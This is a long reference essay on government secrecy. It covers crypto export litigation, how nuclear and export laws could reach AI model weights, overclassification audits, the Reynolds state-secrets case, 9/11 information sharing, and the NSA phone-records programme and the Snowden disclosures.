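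Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and in 1995 he sued. The trial judge ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is speech. The judge later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed, two to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and that applicants could not go to court over a refusal.

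That September the appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the trial judge dismissed the case in 2003. Bernstein could publish, but the ruling in his favour did not become a binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional.

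### Classified or unrestricted

Export rules caused trouble in other sciences too. Physics Today reported in the 1980s that the government had used them, along with a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that little of the American technology reaching the Soviet Union came through universities or open publication.

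President Reagan responded on 21 September 1985 with directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires controlling such research, the government must classify it. Officials may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research. Agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify research before they award a grant, so that researchers know what they are agreeing to.

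The directive has two large gaps. It covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole.

Officials added new restrictions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) also endorses an open research environment, but proposes automated security checks on funding proposals and, in some cases, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

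### What could apply to an AI developer

NSDD-189 offers little help to a developer that pays for its own research, and it also excludes proprietary research. Whether the other laws apply depends on what the developer has made and what it does with it. A model's weights are the numbers set in training that determine how it responds.

| Law | Model weights | A training method | A model that can produce weapons information |
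|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Probably no trigger, unless they contain nuclear secrets | No trigger for a general method | Output that includes restricted data; the act doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that discloses them, which would be unusual | A patent application that an agency considers dangerous | A patent application that discloses how it works |
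| Export controls | An export or deemed export, if a rule or order covers them | The same, if the method is controlled and unpublished | The same, for the model or controlled technical data in its output |

Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a model might disclose restricted data by giving instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if it assembled them from public sources, and that there is a "high chance" of liability. The *Progressive* case supports part of this argument, because Warren accepted that putting scattered public facts together could reveal a secret. But "high chance" seems too confident when the main precedent is one preliminary ruling. The magazine's editors also knew what the article contained and had been warned about it by the Energy Department, whereas a developer may not know what its model will produce until someone asks the right question.

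Government testing could make it harder for an AI developer to deny having "reason to believe" that releasing its model could help a foreign country, if officials had told the developer that the model revealed nuclear secrets. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes joint tests of Anthropic's model by the company and the federal government, and an order from President Biden for agencies to test AI in classified settings.

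Outside researchers might not know whether a model's bomb design was accurate, because accurate designs are secret, and they could break the law by publishing it for other experts to check. They could still warn in general terms that the model seemed dangerous, but readers would have less reason to believe them without seeing the design.

A developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by keeping a training method as a trade secret or publishing it without applying for a patent. Export controls are harder to avoid because they don't depend on an application, and the government has already applied them to AI models in a 2026 order. A licence requirement for unpublished weights or methods could stop a company from sharing them with its own foreign employees. Those employees might then be unable to check a colleague's concerns about a model, as can happen under compartmentalization.

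The constitutional questions are mostly open. A paper explaining a training method looks like ordinary scientific speech, but weights are harder to classify. The panel in Bernstein's case protected source code partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose. A developer could argue that publishing weights lets other researchers study the model and find its dangers. Courts would have to decide whether that makes the weights speech, and whether the government could stop their publication under Warren's reasoning about the disparity of risk.

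## How much is classified without need, and how long harms stay hidden

American officials have complained since the 1950s that their government classifies too much. This can mean classifying information that needs no protection, classifying it at too high a level, or keeping it secret long after the reason for secrecy has gone. Nobody knows how common these faults are, because the well-known figures are mostly guesses by experienced people and most of the audits measured something else.

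### The official reviews

In 1956 a Defense Department committee led by Charles Coolidge warned that overclassification had reached "serious proportions". Two years later a House subcommittee led by John Moss asked why the navy was still keeping a wartime report on shark attacks secret. The report described 69 attacks, 55 from before 1941, and included an article from a 1916 museum quarterly. Both reviews appear in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023), testimony to a Senate committee by a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns against excessive secrecy.

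Goitein's list continues with reviews in 1970, 1985, 1994 and 1997, which all reached much the same conclusion. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up the 1985 commission, led by General Richard Stilwell, after the arrest of navy spies. Its job was to look for weaknesses in security, not to reform classification, yet it also reported that too much information seemed to be classified. The 1997 commission, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, wanted Congress to write the classification rules into law and require a demonstrable need for each secret. Congress largely ignored the idea, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

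The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that overclassification had helped keep agencies from sharing what they knew about the plot. Congress responded with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. According to Courthouse News, the act mostly told agencies to communicate better with one another and mentioned public access only in passing. In testimony in March 2023, Goitein quoted Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, who had written in 2022 that faults in the classification system were undermining national security.

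### Opinions and measurements

People who want a number for overclassification usually quote one of the first three rows below.

| Who | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz, 1970 | Classified scientific and technical information could shrink by up to 90% | Judgment of an expert panel |
| Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under Reagan | Only 10% of classification protects legitimate secrets | Personal estimate |
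| Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, 2004 | About 50% is overclassification | Personal estimate, given to Congress |
| Information Security Oversight Office, 2006 | 24% clearly inappropriate, 12% questionable | Sample of records withdrawn from public access |

The first three figures are opinions. They deserve some weight because they came from people who had seen a great many secrets, but none of those people drew a sample or published a method. The figures also differ by a factor of almost two, and the Seitz figure covers only science and technology.

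The 2006 figures are the best available measurement, but they cover an unusual group of records. Agencies had been removing historical documents from the open shelves of the National Archives on security grounds, and the oversight office checked a sample of the removals. Its director, William Leonard, said that trained classifiers who had the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time". The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* treats the result as a snapshot of classification across the government.

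The audit's error rate may not hold for classified documents in general. The withdrawn records were old and had already been public, so fewer of them probably needed protection than new military plans would. But the people withdrawing them had made a deliberate decision about each one, which is more care than most documents get. The first difference would make the audit's error rate higher than the general rate and the second would make it lower, and the audit can't show which matters more. It does show that trained reviewers were often wrong, though they were right in most cases.

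A smaller set of decisions comes from the panel of officials that hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document. In fiscal year 2024 it ruled on 33 documents, released 20 in full and six in part, and kept seven secret, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Some of the released papers concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961 and may well have deserved their classification then. Requesters also presumably appeal the refusals they think are weakest. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often officials are wrong to classify a document in the first place, but better evidence that agencies keep documents secret for too long.

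### What the inspectors general counted

After the 2010 act, inspectors general reviewed classification in their own departments. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, examined 141 documents and found 357 marking errors. Most involved the fields that should identify who classified the document, the source of the classification, or the date it ends. Horowitz said he had found no sign of widespread misclassification.

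His examples include an official who had classified the names of public laws because they might "expose the nature of a classified program". An FBI official had wrongly classified watch-list information and explained that he was following the practice at another intelligence agency where he had worked.

The Pentagon's inspector general found faults in 70 per cent of the documents and every email it reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the review superficial because it examined how people had marked documents, not whether the contents needed protection. The criticism seems fair, since a correctly marked document may contain nothing worth hiding, and a missile design may still need protection even if its source line is missing.

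The oversight office's newest figures have the same limitation. Its inspectors looked at 161 classified documents in fiscal year 2024 and found errors in 34 per cent. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. The office also counted 1,661 officials authorized to make original classifications. At one agency, none of the four officials with this authority had used it in nearly 15 years.

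### Why there is no overall rate

Inspectors count markings partly because they have no accepted definition of overclassification. The legal standard depends on a prediction of harm, and competent people disagree about such predictions. The State Department sometimes approves the release of a document that the CIA insists on keeping secret, and an auditor would have to decide whether the CIA had overclassified it or the State Department had underclassified it.

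It is also unclear what to count. If one official needlessly classifies a fact and a thousand colleagues copy it into their reports, that could count as one mistake or as a thousand and one. One agency claimed to have produced hundreds of classified documents, but the oversight office found that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies of them.

Reliably estimating the share of classified material that doesn't need to be secret would require an agreed definition of needless secrecy, a random sample of current documents, and reviewers who don't work for the agency that classified them. None of the studies here had all three. The evidence supports the claim that needless secrecy is common, but not that it accounts for half or nine-tenths of classified material.

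### Why officials classify too much

The Coolidge committee noticed in 1956 that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing something sensitive but rarely for protecting too much. The rules now allow penalties even for negligent classification. But Goitein told the Senate that nobody had ever suffered serious consequences for classifying too much, and that agencies had no regular way of finding out who was doing it.

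It is easy to see why an official would keep any single document secret. If a released document later helps an attacker, people may die and the official who released it may lose their career. Keeping one harmless page secret does little harm, and that harm falls on strangers. It is also faster to copy the marking from an earlier document, which takes seconds, than to decide that a page is harmless. Former staff in the Defense Secretary's office admitted that they classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision, to be safe.

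Some classification guides encourage needless secrecy. In a 2005 guide, the State Department told staff to classify information about certain international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions". That probably applies to most of what diplomats write. In 2006 an American diplomat classified a paragraph explaining which family holds which party at a wedding in Dagestan, in southern Russia.

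Officials also classify material for private reasons. A retired intelligence official told the journalist Ted Gup that colleagues classified papers so that busy superiors would read them. Intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some material to keep it from staff at another agency, the National Counterterrorism Center. Melissa Mahle, a former covert CIA officer, said that an officer could deal with a colleague's objections to an operation by classifying the operation and moving it into a channel that the colleague cannot access.

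Mahle's tactic matters most for warnings because it removes the person who noticed a problem. Officials can use it without breaking any rule, because they decide who needs to know.

### Decades of review

In several years, officials classified information for 25 years more often than for the default of ten years or less. An agency is unlikely to look at a document again during those 25 years unless somebody asks for it. After 25 years, the presidential order requires automatic declassification "whether or not the records have been reviewed", subject to nine exemptions. Goitein says agencies ignore this requirement and review the records anyway.

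The reviews are slow because several agencies may have an interest in one document. The National Archives cannot declassify another agency's secrets, so it sends the file back to the agency that created it, which may send parts of it to others. In 2009, President Obama ordered agencies to clear a backlog of 25-year-old records by December 2013, but they missed the deadline. In an August 2026 notice quoted by ExecutiveGov, the Air Force put the department's paper backlog at about 140 million pages and acknowledged frequent overclassification.

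People who appeal for a particular document may wait just as long. The appeals panel had about 1,200 cases pending in fiscal year 2024. It decided 14 that year and closed another 44 because the requester had withdrawn or the appeal didn't qualify. At that rate, the panel would need about 20 years to clear the queue, even if nobody filed another appeal.

### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

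Judges could correct officials who exaggerate the need for secrecy, but they often defer to them, largely because of United States v. Reynolds, a 1953 Supreme Court case about a military plane crash.

On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused, arguing that disclosure would harm national security. The trial judge told the government to let him read the report in private. It refused again, and he ruled for the widows.

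The Supreme Court reversed his decision in March 1953 by six votes to three. It recognised the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would reveal military secrets. A judge has to decide whether the danger exists, but the court warned judges not to insist on seeing the evidence once the government has shown the danger. The justices had not read the accident report. They also thought the widows could make their case without it, because the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

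The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the dead engineers, came across a copy through the internet. It attributed the crash to an engine fire and recorded that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields its own orders required. It contained no technical description of the secret equipment.

The families went back to court, claiming that the government had deceived the justices. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005. It reasoned that the government might have meant that details of the B-29 itself were sensitive, which was not absurd in 1950, when the bomber was still in service. The case doesn't prove that anyone lied, but it shows how little the Supreme Court could know about the document it was protecting. A judge who had read the document could have asked why the Air Force couldn't remove the sensitive details and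 give the widows the passages about heat shields.

The precedent has been useful to the government ever since. In some later cases, courts have dismissed the whole lawsuit because it could not proceed without the secret evidence.

### How long harms stayed hidden

The table gives the disclosure lag for *Reynolds* and for cases described elsewhere in this reference. Lags of more than a year are rounded to the nearest year.

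| Case | Harm or activity began | Officials knew | Public learned | Lag from start | Lag from official knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | February 1947 | 1976 | 31 years | 29 years |
| Radon in uranium mines | 1948 | 1951 | 1959 | 11 years | 8 years |
| Missing heat shields in *Reynolds* | October 1948 | By August 1950 | 2000 | 51 years | About 50 years |
| Green Run at Hanford | December 1949 | At once | February 1986 | 36 years | 36 years |
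| Bikini fallout on the *Lucky Dragon* | 1 March 1954 | Within days, for the fallout | Mid-March 1954 | About 2 weeks | Less than 2 weeks |
| Secret raids on North Vietnam | 1964 | At once | June 1971 | 7 years | 7 years |
| Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | October 2001 | At once | June 2013 | 12 years | 12 years |

The lag for the plutonium injections can be counted from their start in 1945 or from official knowledge in February 1947, when the declassification officer objected to releasing the report. If the lag ends with the *Science Trends* article of 1976, it is 31 or 29 years. If it ends with the *Albuquerque Tribune* series of 1993, which reached far more people, it is 48 or 46 years. Either end date is reasonable, and the 17 years between them are longer than the whole lag for the Vietnam raids.

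Men began working in the uranium mines in 1948. Researchers resolved the main scientific doubt about radon in 1951. The first federal warning appeared in 1959, 11 years after the work began and 8 years after the doubt was resolved. Hardly any of this delay came from classification, so classification may not explain all of the delay in the other rows either.

The phone-records row is also simplified, because newspapers reported part of the story in 2006. The Trinity test is not in the table because people learned about the exposures bit by bit over decades, so there is no single date when they became public knowledge.

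In most of these cases, somebody in charge knew very early, so the delay came from silence rather than slow detection. The *Lucky Dragon* is the exception to the long lags, because the boat carried the evidence to a foreign port.

The table includes only secrets that came out, so averaging its lags would be misleading. Recent cases also skew it, because a programme that began in 2015 can't yet have a lag of 30 years. That alone could make disclosure seem to be getting faster.

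### Secrets kept from other officials

Secrecy also keeps officials from warning one another. The 9/11 Commission wrote that security requirements "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation of information among agencies", and traced the consequences in the case of two of the hijackers.

By March 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa and that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the CIA gave the FBI this information at the time. In June 2001 an FBI analyst showed photographs of Mihdhar's associates to agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda. She held back some of what she knew about him because markings on the intelligence reports restricted sharing with criminal investigators. Officials put both men on a watch list only in late August, less than three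 weeks before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

Classification was only part of the problem. Officials also misunderstood the legal limits on passing intelligence to criminal investigators, and some failed to see why a visa mattered. Nobody can be sure better sharing would have stopped the attacks. But compartmentalization was working largely as designed, so each official saw only a fragment of the intelligence and few could tell who else needed it.

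The commission also concluded that news of Zacarias Moussaoui's arrest, together with a public warning about hijacking, might have derailed the plot. Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had been taking flying lessons, was arrested by the FBI in August 2001. One of the plot's organisers later told interrogators that its leaders might have called it off if they had heard about the arrest. The usual argument for secrecy is that it keeps an enemy from learning what the government knows, but in this case learning it might have deterred the enemy.

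A government that gives more officials the fragments of information they might need also gives more people the chance to leak them. After 2001 the State Department made many of its cables available on a military network, which is how Chelsea Manning was able to copy them for WikiLeaks.

Some of the commission's own evidence is still secret, although the commission wanted the public to see as much of its work as possible. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board asks for the release of a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings contained about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks. The board also wants 17 interview records released, including those of the president and vice president. It was still pressing for both sets of records as the 25th anniversary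 of the attacks approached, according to its blog post *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026).

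## Mass surveillance and the Snowden disclosures, 2001 to 2020

In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the NSA to intercept certain international communications without warrants and to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Over the next decade, judges, legislators, inspectors and newspaper editors learned about parts of this surveillance. Officials publicly confirmed the phone records programme only after journalists began publishing files in June 2013 from Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old NSA contractor.

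### What the NSA collected

The phone records were metadata, meaning the numbers on each call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said. *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch, explains how analysts used the records. An analyst started with a number that officials had reason to connect with terrorism, looked up every number in contact with it, and then repeated the step twice with the numbers found. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, these three "hops" would take in about a million numbers.

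Bush kept renewing the order, usually every month or two. A few members of Congress knew about it, as did the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to rule on requests for national security surveillance.

The most effective early objection came from Justice Department lawyers. In 2003 they began to re-examine the legal basis for the surveillance and decided that they might not be able to defend all of it. After an argument in March 2004 that brought several senior officials close to resigning, Bush stopped one part, the bulk collection of internet metadata. The lawyers had forced the president to find a better legal basis, but the NSA resumed the collection after only four months, when the secret court approved it under a different law in July.

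### How the secret court read section 215

The phone records came under the court's supervision partly because of the press. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the government was intercepting calls and emails without warrants. The article did not mention the phone records, but it worried the companies handing them over, and reporters at *USA Today* were already investigating. The government therefore sought a court order compelling the companies to cooperate.

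The government chose section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed in October 2001, as the legal basis for collecting phone records in bulk. Section 215 let the FBI ask the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for "any tangible things", such as business records, for a terrorism investigation. In March 2006 Congress required reasonable grounds to believe the items were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government argued that everybody's phone records were relevant, because contact chaining, which traces calls from one number to the next, worked only if the NSA had the whole collection to search. Most readers would take "relevant" to cover only the records of suspects and perhaps of people around them.

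Judge Malcolm Howard accepted this on 24 May 2006 in a ten-page order that did not explain why the law allowed it. Judges renewed the order about every ninety days, but none wrote an opinion justifying it until August 2013, after the leak.

The oversight board concluded that section 215 did not authorize the programme. The NSA was collecting records with no link to any particular investigation, and if every call in the country counted as "relevant", the term set no limit. The law also had no provision for making companies hand over each day's new records, and it named the FBI, not the NSA, as the recipient. Two of the board's five members disagreed. One, Rachel Brand, called the government's reading reasonable and noted that more than a dozen judges of the secret court had upheld it. Their agreement carries less weight because nobody had argued the other side before them.

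The court imposed rules, and the NSA broke them. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that an automated "alert list" was checking incoming records against nearly 18,000 phone numbers. Officials had approved fewer than 2,000 of those as having a suspected link to terrorism. The court found that the NSA's systems had never been properly designed to follow the court's rules. Brand pointed out that the government had reported these violations itself and corrected them under the court's supervision years before Snowden's disclosures. This is good evidence that secret oversight can fix mistakes. But the list had been running since before the court's first order, and the judges learned about it only when the government told them.

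### Earlier attempts to object

In September 2002 three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Diane Roark, who had monitored the agency for the House Intelligence Committee, joined them. They mainly alleged that the NSA had wasted money by choosing an expensive data-analysis system called Trailblazer over ThinThread, a cheaper one whose designers said it protected Americans' privacy better. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the inspectors as a confidential witness. The inspectors' report of December 2004 broadly supported the allegation of waste, but it was classified, and the public got a heavily censored version only in 2011.

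In 2007, while looking for the source of the *Times* story, FBI agents searched the homes of all four complainants and of Drake. Drake was not the source, though he had talked to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about waste at the NSA. In 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for retaining secret documents. The case collapsed days before his trial in June 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and avoided prison. John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had revealed the complainants' identities to the Justice Department.

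The complaint was mostly about money, so it doesn't show whether an inspector general would have stopped the surveillance. But the case gave other NSA staff a reason to distrust official channels, and Snowden later cited Drake's treatment as an influence.

*New York Times* reporters James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had the story of the NSA's warrantless interception in the autumn of 2004, before that year's presidential election. Officials told the editors that publication would help terrorists avoid detection, and the newspaper held the story for more than a year. The Pentagon Papers ruling would have made an injunction very hard to get, but the government didn't need one because the editors agreed to wait. The *Times* published the story on 16 December 2005, when Risen was about to reveal the programme in a book. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was also collecting call records,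 but officials would not confirm it.

Congress had two good opportunities to debate the NSA's collection of phone records, in 2010 and 2011, because section 215 would expire unless legislators extended it. They extended it both times. The intelligence and judiciary committees had received the court's original order. Other members could at most read a five-page summary in a secure room, and they could not take their notes away. Their personal staff could not get the clearances needed to help them. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not offer the summary to the rest of the House. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, members who read the summary could learn that the NSA was getting "substantially all" the calls handled by certain companies, but not how far a single search could reach or why section 215 permitted any of it.

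Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, tried to warn the public without revealing the secret. In May 2011 Wyden said in the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. The constitutional protection that Senator Gravel had relied on in 1971 would probably have protected Wyden from prosecution if he had disclosed the interpretation there, although the Senate could still have disciplined him. His hint made the secret a little shallower, in Pozen's terms, because an attentive listener now knew that a secret interpretation existed, but still had little idea what to object to.

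At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question the day before. The answer was false, and committee members who knew the NSA was collecting phone records did not correct it publicly. After the Snowden leak, Clapper apologized and said he had been thinking of a different programme. Prosecutors never charged him.

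Two weeks earlier, in February 2013, the Supreme Court had dismissed another challenge by five votes to four. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had sued over a 2008 law that lets the NSA intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, because they talked to people who were likely targets. emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015) quotes a later court's explanation that the Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs because they relied on a "speculative chain of possibilities". They could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications, and the list of targets was secret.

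### What Snowden took and what editors printed

Snowden began copying files in the summer of 2012, while he was a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) describes how he used software that automatically saved pages from internal websites, searched colleagues' network drives, and got several colleagues to let him use their security credentials. Compartmentalization offers little protection against the people who maintain the computers. Snowden's job involved moving large amounts of data, so the copying set off no alarms.

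Snowden contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the filmmaker Laura Poitras a month later. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong. Greenwald, Poitras, Ewen MacAskill of the *Guardian* and Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* received archives of NSA documents.

On 5 June the *Guardian* published the secret court's order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records every day. A day later the *Guardian* and the *Post* revealed PRISM, under which the NSA obtained the emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American internet companies. The government soon confirmed both programmes.

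Snowden asked the journalists to decide what the public needed to know rather than putting the whole archive online himself. The *Post* consulted officials before publishing, and at first printed only four of the 41 slides in a PRISM presentation. The *Guardian* shared material with American newsrooms, which could keep working on it after British officials pressed the paper to destroy its London copies. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the documents that intelligence agencies believed Snowden had taken.

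The selection of what to disclose sometimes failed. In January 2014 the *Times* posted a document whose blacked-out passages readers could recover. Snowden himself had told the *South China Morning Post* in June 2013 about NSA hacking of computers in Hong Kong and mainland China, a subject that had little to do with Americans' privacy.

### How useful the phone records were

Officials defended the two programmes by listing 54 terrorism cases in which at least one had helped. The oversight board used classified files to examine in detail the 12 cases that involved phone records, and sorted them by what the records had contributed. Some cases fit more than one category.

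| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no known American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Supplied leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot | 0 |

Officials defending the phone records programme often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA found the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, by monitoring the emails of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records produced a number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation.

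Brand thought this was the wrong test. She argued that the records were kept in case of a future attack, when analysts might need to search several companies' data within hours, and that such records might have helped prevent the 2001 attacks. She has a point that a preventive tool can be worth having before anyone has needed it. But the same argument could justify keeping almost any collection forever. The September 11 example is also weaker than it sounds, because the CIA already knew that one of the hijackers had an American visa but had not told the FBI.

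The board recommended ending the programme. It had seen no evidence that officials were deliberately abusing the records, but thought that storing five years of everyone's call records seriously intruded on privacy and might discourage people from talking to journalists, lawyers or campaign groups. Brand considered the actual intrusion small because people looked at only a tiny fraction of the records. She still agreed that the NSA should give up the third hop and keep records for less time.

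### The courts and Congress respond

The leaked Verizon order enabled the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, to show that the NSA was collecting its call records. Earlier plaintiffs had lacked such evidence. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the ACLU had the right to sue and that records of every call were not "relevant" in the sense the law required, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* (2015) explains. The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional or order the NSA to stop, and they left a lower court to decide whether an injunction was necessary, according to the summary of the Second Circuit's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015).

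Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it. On 2 June it passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection that November. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two hops of a number with a suspected link to terrorism. The act also let the secret court hear from outside lawyers in important new cases and required the government to release some version of the court's significant opinions. The NSA abandoned the replacement system in 2019 after technical problems, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

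The programme ran for almost twelve years while only selected officials, judges and legislators could examine it, and ended less than two and a half years after the public could examine it too.

In September 2020 a federal appeals court in California ruled on the one case in which phone records had arguably identified an unknown suspect. In 2007 the NSA had told the FBI about an indirect link between a Somali number it was tracking and a phone in San Diego. The phone belonged to Basaaly Moalin, whom the FBI had investigated some years earlier without finding enough to proceed. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia. The men did not learn that phone records had played a part until after the Snowden leak, when officials used the case to defend the programme.

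The judges held that the bulk collection had violated the surveillance law and might well have been unconstitutional. They upheld the convictions because they found that the collection had not tainted the evidence at trial. After reading the classified record, they also wrote that it contradicted any suggestion by officials that the programme had played an important part in the investigation, which the board had called perhaps the programme's strongest success story.

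### The case against Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee spent two years reviewing the leak. All 22 members, Republicans and Democrats, signed its report in September 2016, concluding that Snowden had done "tremendous damage" to national security. The *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says that he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents, and that the vast majority had nothing to do with anyone's privacy but concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes that would interest America's adversaries. The committee said that because of the leak the country had lost sources of intelligence that had saved American lives, and that repairing the damage would eventually cost billions of dollars.

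Snowden said his breaking point was Clapper's false answer in March 2013. But the committee noted that he had begun mass copying eight months earlier, two weeks after his managers reprimanded him over an argument about computer updates. By one second-hand account, a colleague recalled that he did not think the NSA was violating Americans' privacy. The committee also reported that he had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow in June 2013.

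The public can check few of these charges. When the government released more of the report in December 2016, censors had removed nearly all the specific examples of damage. The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report One Day Before Movie* (2016) had already noted that the unclassified summary cited no evidence of specific harm. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied partly on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers.

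Gellman wrote a rebuttal for The Century Foundation, *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He had a stake in the argument because he had published stories from the archive and was writing a book about it. But he found at least one apparent error. The committee had accused Snowden of lying about a high-school equivalency diploma, and Gellman gave the diploma's number and date from Maryland's records. He also questioned the figure of 1.5 million. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time of the leak, had said that the agency could count only the files Snowden "touched" and might have downloaded.

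Even if that total is too high, Snowden clearly took far more than he needed to expose the phone records. The harm depends partly on who else has the files. The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents and identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them involving military capabilities, but it was estimating the worst possible damage. The committee wrote that American troops would be in greater danger "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information". Snowden says he never shared the full archive with anyone. The committee quoted a Russian legislator who said Snowden had given intelligence to Moscow, but it did not publish evidence of what he had supposedly handed over.

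People also disagree about what counts as damage. After Gellman and a colleague reported that the NSA was breaking into the links between companies' data centres, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo decided to encrypt those links. The agency probably lost intelligence as a result, but the companies' customers gained protection from the NSA and other spies. Gellman accepts that the disclosures did some harm but thinks they did more good. The public evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the agencies lost useful intelligence because of the leak, but nobody outside the government can tell how much.

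### Whether a contractor could have complained lawfully

The committee argued that Snowden had not needed to go to the press. A 1998 law let contractors take classified complaints to the intelligence committees, and he could also have approached an inspector general. He claimed to have told more than ten officials about his concerns, but the committee found no evidence that he had. It found one relevant email, which he sent to the NSA's lawyers in April 2013. In it he asked whether an executive order could override a statute, but he did not mention any surveillance that he considered illegal.

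The House Intelligence Committee's claim that the law would have protected Snowden from retaliation was weaker. The committee conceded that the 1998 law did not explicitly forbid reprisals, and relied instead on a Defense Department regulation and a statute for defence contractors that mainly covered violations related to their contracts. Congress amended that statute to exclude contractors working for intelligence agencies, effective July 2013. Gellman cites a *Washington Post* examination that found the claim of protection largely incorrect.

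Snowden could therefore have complained lawfully, at some risk to his career. A complaint about the phone records would probably have achieved little. The intelligence committees already knew about the programme and had twice supported extending the law behind it, and the secret court had been approving the programme for seven years. An inspector general would probably have replied that it was legal. Wyden and Udall agreed with Snowden about the programme and had much more power than he did, yet they had been unable to start a public debate.

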